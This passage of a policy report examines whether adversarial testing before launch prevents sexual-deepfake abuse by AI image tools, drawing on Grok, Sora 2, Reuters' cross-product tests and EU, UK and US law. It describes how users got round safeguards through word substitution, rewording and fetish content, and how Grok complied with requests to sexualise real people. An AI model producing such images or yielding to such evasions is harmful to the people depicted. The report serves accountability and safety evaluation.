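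The independent audit is the most useful of these measures, provided the auditor attacks the product and doesn't just read its policies. None of the recommendations explicitly requires an adversarial test before the next launch. The last one comes closest, but it is only a request for an update on something xAI was already considering.

### The companies' defence

The companies told the Commissioner that "adversarial users" had deliberately got round the safeguards with seemingly innocent words. After Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026, xAI, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, again said that such users had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and that it had acted promptly to tighten them (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).

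Some users certainly evaded Grok's safeguards. Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that people openly traded ways around Grok's limits and that the companies were slow to close them (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). But evasion is unlikely to account for most of the images, because direct requests often worked. Conger and colleagues describe users who in many cases simply asked Grok to remove women's clothes, and the worker's 90% estimate also concerned direct requests. Virginia further alleges that Grok's published instructions included the phrase "assume good intent" and placed few restrictions on sexual content.

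Even users' workarounds were foreseeable, since replacing a forbidden word with a harmless one is among the first things a red team tries. A check on the finished image can catch the result regardless of the prompt's wording.

The companies also say that they act on violations, and there is evidence for this. X suspended accounts and reported some to the police. Maruf reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* that in July 2026 xAI sued a user whom it accused of turning ordinary photographs into CSAM.

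But enforcement was patchy. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. xAI sends reports to the US clearinghouse NCMEC, which has complained that these reports almost always lack key information. Harrison Dupré writes that this made more than 90% of them useless.

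### Would safeguards before launch have prevented it?

The Commissioner concluded that robust safeguards before launch would likely have prevented Grok from making harmful sexualised deepfakes, at a comparable cost and with comparable benefits to users. He inferred this without running an experiment, and the inference is stronger for some of the harm than for the rest.

It is very plausible that a stronger assessment before launch would have prevented much of the public flood of images on X. The requests were simple, so a basic filter could have stopped many of them. xAI introduced its block on @Grok within 11 days, during a crisis, and less than a week later the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen by more than four fifths. The company could have built the same block in the eight months after it added image editing to @Grok. The block would have barely affected legitimate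 users, since few people need a chatbot to edit a picture of a stranger to show them in underwear.

Early safeguards might also have stopped the number of requests from growing. Every public reply from @Grok showed other users a request that worked, and many of them copied it. If the first few hundred requests had failed, users would have had far fewer examples to copy.

The inference is weaker for the app and website, where explicit pictures continued to appear after the January fixes. Determined users would probably have managed to make some explicit images with any version of Grok, and others would have used nudifying apps. Better safeguards would have reduced the harm in those cases but not prevented it, although a picture made with a nudifying app doesn't automatically appear in front of the victim's followers.

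The evidence is less encouraging on whether an abuse test would have led to those safeguards. One obstacle was xAI's policy, which prohibited sexualising children and depicting real people "in a pornographic manner". X didn't announce a ban on putting real people in bikinis until mid-January. Under the earlier rules, a tester might have recorded a picture of a classmate in a tiny bikini as a pass, just as a tester applying Meta's rules could have passed a romantic conversation with a child.

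The other obstacle was that the companies already had much of the information a test would have produced. X's safety staff had warned managers, a worker had seen Grok comply with requests to undress people, and millions of users had seen a post about it. A formal result, such as 45 failures in 50 attempts, would have been harder to dismiss than a warning in a meeting. But it would have prevented the harm only if someone at xAI with the authority to hold back the feature had been willing to do so.

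## Comparing launches: is there less abuse where there was more testing?

Grok's image editing launched after little visible testing, and an enormous amount of abuse followed. This is consistent with the idea that testing prevents abuse but doesn't prove it, because Grok also differed from its rivals in its rules, its features and its public posting of pictures.

A randomized experiment could show whether testing before launch reduces abuse. Researchers would take twenty companies about to launch similar image editors, pick ten at random to do three months of abuse testing, and compare the number of victims in each group a year later. No company would agree to this, so the evidence has to come from weaker comparisons: one product before and after a fix, several products given the same requests, or counts of reported incidents.

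### What would count as evidence

A company can test a change to its safeguards by sending its product the same abusive requests before and after. If the grader also stays the same, any difference too large to be chance must come from the product. In September 2026, OpenAI gave the same set of prompts to Images 2.0 and its two successors. The newer models showed fewer forbidden sexual pictures, but the differences were not statistically significant.

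The test may have been too small to show a significant improvement. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts where the old and new models had different outcomes and checks whether they favour one model more than chance would explain. If the set was as small as the published percentages allow, the old model failed on only four sexual prompts. Even if a new model had passed all four and failed no others, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided 12.5% of the time (2 × ½⁴), which is above OpenAI's 5% threshold. With six such prompts, the figure would be 3.1%, which is low enough, but at the old model's failure rate of about 2%, it would take about 290 prompts to find six failures. As products get safer, companies need larger tests to show an improvement. Even a clear improvement on a fixed set of prompts may shrink in real use, as it did for sexual content involving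 minors between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

A stronger comparison would switch a new filter on for a randomly chosen half of a product's accounts and compare the two halves. This would separate the filter's effect from changes in what users ask for, which X did not do when it claimed to have halved Grok's violations. But withholding a filter that the company already expects to work would be hard to justify, because the people shown in the other accounts' pictures never agreed to go without its protection.

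Incident counts are the hardest to interpret, because the number of reported incidents depends on much more than the safeguards:

**reported incidents = users × abusive attempts per user × share that succeed × share that come to light**

Safeguards are meant to lower the share of abusive requests that a product fulfils. Suppose two image editors have the same number of users, receive the same number of abusive requests and fulfil 1% of them. One posts its images publicly, and half of its failures are reported. The other shows images only to the user who requested them, and one failure in 1,000 is reported. The first would have 500 times as many reported incidents, although its safeguards are no worse. Researchers could count Grok's images only because @Grok posted them publicly.

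Adjusting for the number of users removes only one of these differences. The second number also depends on the third, because a product that fulfils abusive requests attracts people who want to make them.

### Why careful companies are hard to compare

A company that tests a lot usually also forbids more content, filters more and offers fewer risky features, all of which reduce abuse. xAI gave Grok Imagine a "Spicy" mode for nudity, while OpenAI blocked nudity in Sora. If people then make fewer sexual images of real people with Sora than with Grok Imagine, some of the difference comes from OpenAI's rule and would exist without any testing.

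Adjusting for all of these differences would be a mistake, though, because testing may have caused some of them. A company might remove photo uploads because testers found them dangerous, or its lawyers might have ruled them out before testing began. The missing feature is a result of testing only in the first case, but the product would look the same to the public in both.

It is almost impossible for outsiders to measure how much testing a company did. OpenAI reports "thousands" of adversarial prompts for Sora 2 but does not say how many testers it used or how many days they spent, and xAI has published nothing comparable for the edit button. With so few launches and no common measure of effort, nobody can calculate a meaningful correlation between testing and abuse.

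Incident data also leaves out the products that companies cancelled. Suppose twenty companies each plan one product, and ten of them test thoroughly while the other ten don't. In each group, eight ordinary products would lead to 100 incidents each, and two dangerous ones would lead to 1,000 each. The companies that test thoroughly cancel their two dangerous products. A researcher who compares only the ordinary products will find 100 incidents per product in both groups and conclude that testing achieved nothing, when it prevented 2,000 incidents.

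Meta's unreleased chatbot may be an example of testing that stopped a launch, if Meta did hold it back because of the test results. ChatGPT's adult mode is a less certain example, because OpenAI also had commercial reasons to shelve it. A company can easily claim afterwards that it cancelled a product for safety.

### Sora 2: a launch with more testing

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, on 30 September 2025, along with an app where people shared their videos in a feed. Sora 2 is useful to compare with Grok because OpenAI and xAI both put realistic image-making inside a social network within three months of each other, but OpenAI did far more visible preparation.

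OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes how outside testers from its Red Team Network tried to produce sexual content, nudity, violence and other forbidden material. They also tested forbidden uploads, the use of people's likenesses and the protections for young users. OpenAI used the findings to adjust its prompt filters, its lists of blocked terms and the sensitivity of its classifiers.

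OpenAI then restricted the launch to people with an invitation. It limited uploads of realistic pictures of people and of any video, and said it would block videos of public figures. Other real people were supposed to appear only if they had opted in through a feature called cameo, which let users decide who could use their likeness.

OpenAI measured the filters by running its red-team prompts through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which tries to fulfil every request. It graded the resulting videos and checked which ones the filters would stop. The percentages below are error rates, calculated by subtracting OpenAI's results from 100%.

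| Category | Forbidden videos that got past the filters | Acceptable videos wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content without a real person's likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |
| Violence and gore | 4.90% | 3.00% |

These figures are unusually informative because, unlike those in OpenAI's 2026 image cards, they include over-refusals and separate real people from invented ones. When a video used someone's likeness, the filters made fewer errors, both in missing prohibited videos and in blocking acceptable ones. A more sensitive filter alone couldn't explain that, since it would normally block more acceptable videos. OpenAI's extra classifiers for real people may have worked well, or the prompts in that category may have been easier to classify.

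The 1.60% covers only videos that already broke the rules, and OpenAI gives no figure for how many requests would have led to such a video. It is therefore not the chance that an abusive user would succeed. It is also a single number for everything from a suggestive pose to explicit sex.

### The abuse that followed

The first reports came within hours. Justine Ezarik, a YouTuber, let anyone use her likeness and asked people not to abuse it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that one account posted a series of clips of her with an obvious sexual meaning, though the clips as described contained no nudity. The account disappeared from the app before the clips reached Ezarik's own feed.

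The journalist Katie Notopoulos also let anyone use her likeness. A stranger made a video in which she appeared pregnant. The stranger's profile contained only videos of women with large pregnant bellies, which she recognised as fetish content. Willison, in *Sora might have a ’pervert’ problem on its hands*, thought the problem looked intractable because there are so many fetishes that he could hardly imagine a classifier protecting people from all of them.

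He is probably right about classifiers that judge one video at a time, since a video of a pregnant woman is usually harmless. But Notopoulos understood what was going on after a quick look at the profile, which OpenAI could also see, so a check on the whole account would have had a much better chance. OpenAI could also have required each person's approval before anyone else saw a video of them, which doesn't depend on recognising the fetish.

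404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* describes an X account that, from mid-October, posted dozens of Sora videos of women and girls being strangled, most showing a "teenage girl". This was a more ordinary failure, because OpenAI's policy forbade such violence and its testers had covered it, but the filters missed a larger share of forbidden videos in this category than in any other. In November the consumer group Public Citizen sent a letter demanding that OpenAI withdraw Sora. The letter's author told Fortune (2025) that although OpenAI blocked nudity, people were still harassing women with fetish content that got through.

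The protections for teenagers had gaps too. Researchers from the campaign group Ekō opened four new accounts, which Futurism says they registered explicitly to young teenagers. They made 22 videos that broke OpenAI's rules, including some of young people in sexualised poses, according to TechStory. Without the number of attempts, there is no way to calculate a violation rate, but the videos show that a few people with no special access could get past safeguards that OpenAI had described as stricter for minors. Ekō also reports that within minutes of sign-up, the app recommended disturbing videos, including simulated sexual violence, in a feed that OpenAI had intended to be suitable for teenagers.

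TechStory also describes fake toy advertisements in which AI-generated children appeared with sex toys. Likeness controls couldn't have blocked these, because the children didn't exist. The joke relied on making a sexual object look like a toy, so a filter for nudity or sexual acts might miss it.

Most of these videos fell outside what people usually mean by "adult nudity or sexual content", the label on OpenAI's test. A product can do well on that category and still produce a lot of material that both the people who made it and its victims understand as sexual. A team with a broader list of scenarios could have found some of it. Fetish content has long been part of online harassment, and it was an obvious risk for an app that let strangers use a woman's face.

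### What OpenAI changed, and why Sora closed

OpenAI changed some of its rules quickly. Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate complained about videos that showed him making racist remarks, and the actor Bryan Cranston objected to unauthorised copies of his likeness. The National's *Innovation or digital deception?* (2025) reports that OpenAI worked on new guardrails in response. OpenAI also reversed its copyright policy, so that people could use characters only if the owners opted in, rather than unless the owners opted out.

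It is harder to find out whether sexual abuse declined. OpenAI later published a longer description of Sora's safeguards, including ways to report videos and block other users. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* notes that the published summary includes no outside evaluation of how well they worked. Repeating the launch-day test would have helped, especially with fetish content added as a category.

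Sora then closed, which ended any chance of a long comparison. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) now carries a notice that Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, attributes the closure to how much computing power Sora used. By October OpenAI was planning to bring it back, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, which describes the closure as part of a cull of server-intensive "side projects". So the closure shouldn't count as a withdrawal for safety reasons or as evidence that the abuse had become unmanageable.

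The sexual and violent Sora videos described above showed either people who didn't exist or women who had let strangers use their likenesses. Grok's victims were mostly women who had posted an ordinary photograph. The most likely reason for the difference is OpenAI's limits on uploads and its consent rule, which are restrictions on features rather than filters. Testing may also have contributed, since according to the system card, internal red teamers helped to identify risks such as non-consensual use of likeness and to shape the response.

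That comparison covers the kind of abuse but not the amount, because nobody published a large random sample of Sora's videos like the ones researchers took of Grok's images.

### The same requests, sent to several products

Reuters reporters made a more direct comparison in January 2026, after X had announced its restrictions on Grok. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes how nine reporters, six men and three women in the US and UK, uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. Using their own photographs meant that the test created no real victims. They asked Grok to put the person in a sexually provocative or humiliating pose, and invented stories in which the person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented.

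In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. For 31 of those 45, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and for 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade them. In the second round, on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts. The reporters gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama identical or nearly identical prompts, and all three refused every one.

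The fall from 82% to 67% between rounds could easily be chance. A gap that large would appear roughly one time in ten even if nothing had changed. Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had altered anything. Some prompts were also follow-ups in the same conversation, so there were fewer independent trials than prompts.

The gap between Grok and its rivals is far too large to be due to chance. The published account doesn't give how many prompts each rival received, but if each received all 98, the 3/*n* rule puts their failure rate on such requests below about 3%, compared with 76% for Grok over both rounds.

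The test doesn't show why Grok failed more often than the other products. xAI announced its ban on putting real people in bikinis only in mid-January, about when the first round took place, whereas the other companies' products already treated such requests as abuse. The cause may have been poor filters, rules that had been permissive until days before, or both. Reuters also didn't ask for nudity or explicit sex, so the results don't show how the four products compare on the most serious requests.

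The reporters also made the prompts easier to refuse by saying that the person had not consented. Someone who wants a picture of a colleague in a bikini has no reason to tell the chatbot that the colleague would hate it. WIRED had reported in December 2025 that people were using Google's and OpenAI's tools to put women in bikinis. Both findings can be true, because a chatbot may refuse a request that describes cruelty but comply with one that looks like fashion. The companies may also have tightened their rules in the weeks between.

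The Guardian tried a different request in October 2026, asking chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab but refused to remove the woman's dress. Gemini first refused to remove the hijab, on the grounds that it couldn't remove clothing or head coverings without consent, but complied when the reporter reworded the request.

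| Test | Request | Grok | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, January 2026 | Sexualise a real person who has not consented | Complied with 74 of 98 | Refused all | Refused all |
| Guardian, October 2026 | Remove a hijab | Complied | Complied | Complied after rewording |
| Guardian, October 2026 | Remove a dress | Refused, then offered a "less explicit version" | Refused | Not reported |

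Grok's refusal to remove the dress is weak evidence of progress since January. It was a response to a single request about an invented woman, and the milder version Grok offered might have put her in underwear.

ChatGPT's explanation for the hijab result was that removing a hijab changes a head covering, while removing a dress exposes the body. Only its later replies acknowledged that uncovering the hair of a woman who wears a hijab can violate her privacy. An image of an uncovered head is not usually considered nude or sexual, so it falls outside most definitions of NCII, and a red team using those definitions would record a pass. But someone who makes such a picture to shame a woman exploits her choice to keep part of herself covered, much as someone who makes a fake nude does. The safeguards seem to have been quite consistent in protecting only against bare skin, though Tech Times UK's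 *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) describes the results as inconsistencies.

Sending the same requests to rival products takes few resources, and nine reporters who did this produced more useful evidence about those products than the companies had published. These tests would be better if testers published the total number of attempts for every product, repeated each prompt, and included versions that don't mention consent. Meta may already hold the largest such comparison for chatbots and children, from its Cannes project, but it hasn't published the replies.

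### The 821 incidents

In August 2026 the cybersecurity firm Resemble AI published an analysis of 821 deepfake incidents from the first half of the year. About one in six involved non-consensual sexual imagery of adults or children, according to Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks*. The headline's claim that Grok "was linked to most of them" is based on Grok accounting for 87% of the AI-generated files.

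Grok's 87% is a share of files, not incidents. The Riverfront Times explains that the figure refers to files that researchers could trace to a particular tool, and gives a total of roughly 3.46 million synthetic files. It also cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of about 3 million sexualised Grok images. Three million is 87% of 3.46 million, so this one episode would account for Grok's whole share of files, but it would count as only one of 821 incidents.

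The 87% figure therefore adds little to the earlier counts of Grok's images, and it has the same weaknesses as the 3 million estimate it relies on.

The 87% figure also isn't adjusted for the number of people using each tool. Adjusting for that would probably make Grok look worse, since ChatGPT has far more users. But it still wouldn't show how often each product fulfils an abusive request, because Grok's images were public and most of ChatGPT's are not.

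Counts based on news reports are also biased toward well-known products. Resemble AI describes its *Deepfake & Agentic AI Incident Database* as a census of publicly reported incidents, and requires anyone who submits a case to supply a public article. Journalists are more likely to write about a famous chatbot than about a school where a boy used an obscure website, and if they do cover the school, they may never learn which website he used.

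TechRound reports a Cybernews analysis of AI incidents in 2025 that ranks the products differently. ChatGPT appeared in 35 cases, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each. Most of the incidents named no tool. The count included copyright disputes and mental health cases as well as abuse, and a case involving a million pictures counted the same as a case involving one. Claude tied with Grok even though it doesn't generate images. Neither ranking is a sound basis for choosing the safer image generator.

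### Where products differ, and where they don't

Products differ most in how they respond to a plain request to sexualise a photograph of a real person. Grok fulfilled about three quarters of the Reuters prompts, and its rivals fulfilled none. This abuse takes the least skill, so a company's choices about it matter most to potential victims. The comparison shows that a company could offer a popular image tool in January 2026 that did not fulfil these requests, though it doesn't prove that testing caused the difference.

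Meta's record suggests that misuse often depends on what a company decides about a particular harm rather than on its general level of care. Llama refused everything Reuters asked for, while other Meta chatbots had engaged in sexual roleplay with teenagers under rules that allowed romantic talk with children. Meta had red teamers, lawyers and safety staff throughout, but it had forbidden the first kind of content and been much less strict about the second.

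A product's features also make a large difference to how much it is abused. An app that limits photo uploads gives people far less opportunity to make fake nude images of a classmate, however good its filters are.

Products differ less when users disguise their requests. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Mindgard got sexual images from both ChatGPT and Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). In October, Ars Technica reported that new image models from OpenAI and Google could still produce nudity. None of these products fully prevents this kind of abuse, though the findings don't show that they fail equally often.

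Content that is sexual or degrading only in context also seems to get through in every product anyone has checked. The pregnancy videos on Sora and the edits that removed hijabs both passed because nothing in the picture broke a rule. There is no public comparison of how different products respond to the same requests for child sexual abuse images, because the law prevents reporters from running a test like the one Reuters did.

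Some products are built to do what mainstream chatbots refuse to do. Ten leading nudifying websites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, according to Indicator. Visits don't measure how many images were made, but these figures show no sign that refusals by mainstream chatbots had reduced demand. Some of the people ChatGPT refuses probably use such sites instead, so a fall in abuse on one product can overstate the overall fall. Meta, whose Llama model refused every Reuters prompt, ran at least 9,156 advertisements for nudifying tools on Facebook and Instagram in the autumn of 2025.

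## Legal duties to test before release

When one image editor refuses an abusive request, the user can try another, so a careful company can only partly prevent misuse on its own. A law can set the same minimum for every company. The main laws that apply before a launch are the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act, the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* and some American state laws. Most of them require a written assessment or a safeguard, and only the AI Act's rules for the most capable models explicitly require adversarial testing.

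| Law | Duty before launch | Who has to comply | Adversarial test for sexual abuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Assess the risks of features likely to have a critical impact | Very large platforms and search engines | Not required |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | Developers of the most capable models | Only if the developer treats it as a "systemic" risk |
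| EU AI Act, nudification ban | Have adequate safeguards against NCII and CSAM | Anyone offering an AI system in the EU | Not by name, but hard to comply without one |
| UK Online Safety Act | Assess illegal-content risks before a significant change | Services where users share content, and search services | Not required |
| California's SB 53 | Publish assessments of catastrophic risks | Large developers of the most capable models | Not required |

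### The European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets its strictest rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess serious risks, such as the spread of illegal content, every year and before they deploy any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Grok's image editing seems a clear example of such a feature, since it let people alter other users' photographs on a very large platform. But the platform makes the first decision about which features meet that test and which are part of its service.

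Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined three of X's annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. In one of them, X called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item" because it considered its controls sufficient. Like that rating, the low rating in xAI's privacy assessment depended on safeguards that nobody had publicly shown to work. Vergnolle also found that X understood the protection of minors mostly as checking ages and controlling children's access to the platform, but those measures do not protect a child whose photograph somebody else uploads.

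The Commission has since added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the services under these stricter rules, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. OpenAI will therefore have to assess critical new ChatGPT features before deploying them in the EU. A small nudifying app would be far below the threshold.

The AI Act comes closest to a general duty to red-team. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must carry out and document adversarial tests. The law presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission's AI Office started enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

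Sexual abuse isn't the main concern of these rules, however. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which names four risks they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Mass production of NCII isn't one of the four, though a developer could decide that it is also a systemic risk. xAI signed the code's safety chapter in mid-2025, months before the Grok scandal. The duty applies to the model, but much of the danger in Grok came from the product around it, especially its public replies.

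### What the nudification ban requires

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned certain systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company may not offer an AI system whose purpose is to make such material. It also may not offer a general-purpose system if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

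The regulation doesn't require testing, but a company would struggle to comply without it. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The company must also account for foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable ways to get around the safeguards. An abuse test is the obvious way to show that the safeguards meet this standard.

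The law sets no maximum violation rate. The hypothetical photo app that failed on 40 of 1,000 abusive requests would probably be in legal trouble if it produced explicit pictures of real people, because anyone could reproduce the failures. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether one failure in 1,000 is acceptable, and comparisons between products could help them. Reuters found that three chatbots refused every request to sexualise a photograph, while Grok fulfilled most of them. A company in Grok's position could hardly claim that its safeguards were state of the art.

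But many of the Grok pictures that caused the scandal would fall outside the ban on NCII. The ban covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the regulation specifically excludes partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts. The ban therefore doesn't cover a fake picture of a colleague in an ordinary bikini or an edit that removes a woman's hijab. Pictures of children come under the separate EU definition of CSAM.

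The ban is also limited for downloadable models, because it covers only foreseeable outcomes that don't need "significant technical modification". A developer could argue that retraining a model on pornography counts as such a modification. Under the regulation, developers are expected to respond to reported workarounds, but only with measures reasonable for the way they released the model.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Enforcement may be uneven at first. In the week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*).

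When AI is built into a very large platform, the Commission is the enforcer and starts with the platform's own DSA risk assessment. That assessment is of little help if it omits the AI, but the AI Office can still investigate independently.

### The United Kingdom

The Online Safety Act requires a service to complete a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of illegal-content risks before making any significant change to its design or operation. But a new service has three months after launch to complete its first assessment, according to Ofcom's *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act* (2026).

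So X had to assess a significant new image tool before adding it, but a startup could launch an app for editing and sharing photographs and then take three months to assess it. That is far too long for an image editor, given that Grok posted millions of sexualised pictures in less than two weeks, though it may be reasonable for a small gardening forum.

The Act's coverage also depends on where a picture appears. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot creates without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with other users of the chatbot. Pornographic images need age checks, which protect child viewers but not the person in the picture. Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, which AI Forensics had found could produce more explicit material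 than the version on X.

The government responded by taking a power to extend the Act to more chatbots. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the minister Sarah Jones said chatbots such as Grok would have to "proactively remove" illegal content or face enforcement. When the bill became law in April, chatbots were "set to be brought into scope", according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026).

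Amendment 266 was a more direct proposal to require AI providers to assess whether their systems could generate child abuse material. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, a supporter in the House of Lords called it "quite staggering" that the law didn't already require this. The criticism is fair, because the scheme for authorised testers permits such tests but does not require them.

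### The United States

The main federal law on NCII, the Take It Down Act, applies after publication. It became law in May 2025 and makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain's Crime and Policing Act also sets a 48-hour limit, according to the UK government. It adds personal criminal liability for failing to comply, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026).

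A removal duty helps victims because they don't have to prove that the company was careless. But it starts only when the victim knows about the picture and reports it, and the platform can then lawfully leave the picture up for another 48 hours. A company could meet every removal deadline with a product that had never been tested for abuse.

State laws on testing mostly address dangers other than sexual or abusive content. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most capable models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. It defines these as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so sexual images don't count. Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable measures, when they know a user is a minor, to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit pictures or telling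 the child to engage in sexual conduct. The law doesn't specify a test, but testing would make it easier for a company to show that its measures were reasonable.

State attorneys general can also use general laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. In December 2025, dozens of them wrote to AI companies asking for safety tests before release and for outside evaluators who could publish their findings without the company's approval. Their main concern was chatbots that flatter users or encourage delusions. The letter created no new legal duty, but a company that ignored it would find it harder to claim later that it had not been warned.

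The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a September 2025 bill in Congress from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would require developers of the most advanced models to join a government testing programme before deployment. It mainly targets extreme risks. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley the same month, would let people sue AI developers over defective design or inadequate warnings. This bill would probably do more about sexual abuse, because it covers ordinary consumer products and lets victims challenge a company's failure to take reasonable care.

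### The proceedings over Grok

The European case depends most directly on what happened before release. The European Commission is examining whether X properly assessed the risks of Grok's features and whether it sent the Commission a dedicated risk assessment before deploying them, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). X could lose on the second point even if nobody can establish how many images Grok made. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* lists the provisions at stake as Articles 34, 35 and 42 of the DSA.

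Grok does not appear in the annual reports that Vergnolle examined, but X could have sent a separate assessment privately. The Commission opened the case on 26 January 2026 and had not decided it by early December.

The case Ofcom (2026) opened on 12 January also concerns, in part, whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes. Ofcom later tested the product itself. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that it planned a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok for February and March, using accounts and devices under its own control. Such an audit can show how Grok behaved after the January repairs, but not how the December version behaved.

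In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and set aside the duties that specifically protect children. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still covers the illegal-content risk assessment. As of 14 October, Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision and planned another update before the end of the year. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

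Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It is examining whether the companies built in appropriate safeguards when they developed and deployed Grok. Because the investigation covers xAI as well as X, it can include the standalone Grok service, which Ofcom couldn't investigate.

California's action is more about what Grok produced than about testing. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into xAI on 14 January and two days later sent a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing the images. The validity of that demand didn't depend on whether xAI had tested Grok. New Mexico's later lawsuit is more relevant to testing because the state alleges that testers warned the companies. The state will need internal records to prove what the companies knew before launch.

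### When the test becomes evidence

Red-team records can do a company a lot of damage. At the New Mexico trial, the state's expert used Meta's own red-team report against it, although Meta said the product had never launched. A company's lawyer could conclude that if nobody runs the test, the other side will have no report to find.

A company can act on that lesson without cancelling its tests. It can choose easier prompts, discuss the worst results only in meetings, or run the work through its lawyers and claim it is confidential legal advice. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had interfered with research into children's safety in virtual reality to limit legal risk. Meta denied this. Their testimony concerned user research rather than red teaming, but the same incentive applies to both.

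The invented figures below show when that incentive is strongest. In this example, a court awards $10 million against a company that didn't know about a failure and $50 million against one whose records prove it knew.

| What the company does | Chance of losing a lawsuit | Damages | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | 20% | $10 million | $2 million |
| Tests and fixes nearly everything | 2% | $50 million | $1 million |
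| Tests and halves the risk | 10% | $50 million | $5 million |
| Tests and launches without a fix | 20% | $50 million | $10 million |

A company that can fix nearly everything its tests find should test, even if it cares only about money. The test records that lead to high legal costs belong mostly to companies that found a problem and launched anyway, and one purpose of the law is to make those companies pay more. It is more troubling that a company that tests and halves the risk has more than twice the expected legal cost of one that never tested, even though it has prevented half of the harm.

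Ignorance protects companies less than the table indicates. US courts often hold manufacturers to what a competent expert would have known, so failing to test can itself be evidence of carelessness. Canada's privacy commissioner criticised X and xAI for weak assessments without needing an incriminating test report.

### Making it safer to test than not to

One remedy is to protect good-faith test records from use in court. A 2005 law already gives American hospitals similar protection. They can report mistakes to approved patient-safety organisations, and courts generally can't use those reports against them, although patients can still rely on their ordinary medical records. If a similar rule lowered damages from $50 million to $10 million for the company that halved its risk, its expected cost would fall to $1 million, less than the cost of not testing.

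The objection to protecting test results is that a company could hide what it knew by calling every embarrassing document a test. A court might then never learn that managers saw a terrible result and launched the next day. A reasonable compromise is to protect the results only if the company fixed the failure or held the product back, and never to protect records of the launch decision. Under that rule, New Mexico might have been unable to use Meta's report if Meta really canceled the product because of it, but the state would still have had the emails about the companions that Meta launched.

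Mandatory testing deals with the problem differently, because companies can no longer avoid learning about failures by choosing not to test. The AI Act's documentation duty also makes it harder to leave results unrecorded. But a company can satisfy a vague duty with an easy test, like the Chinese company that was content to be the second least compliant. A useful law would have to specify the kinds of abuse to test for and a minimum number of attempts, and require separate results for content involving real people and for severe failures.

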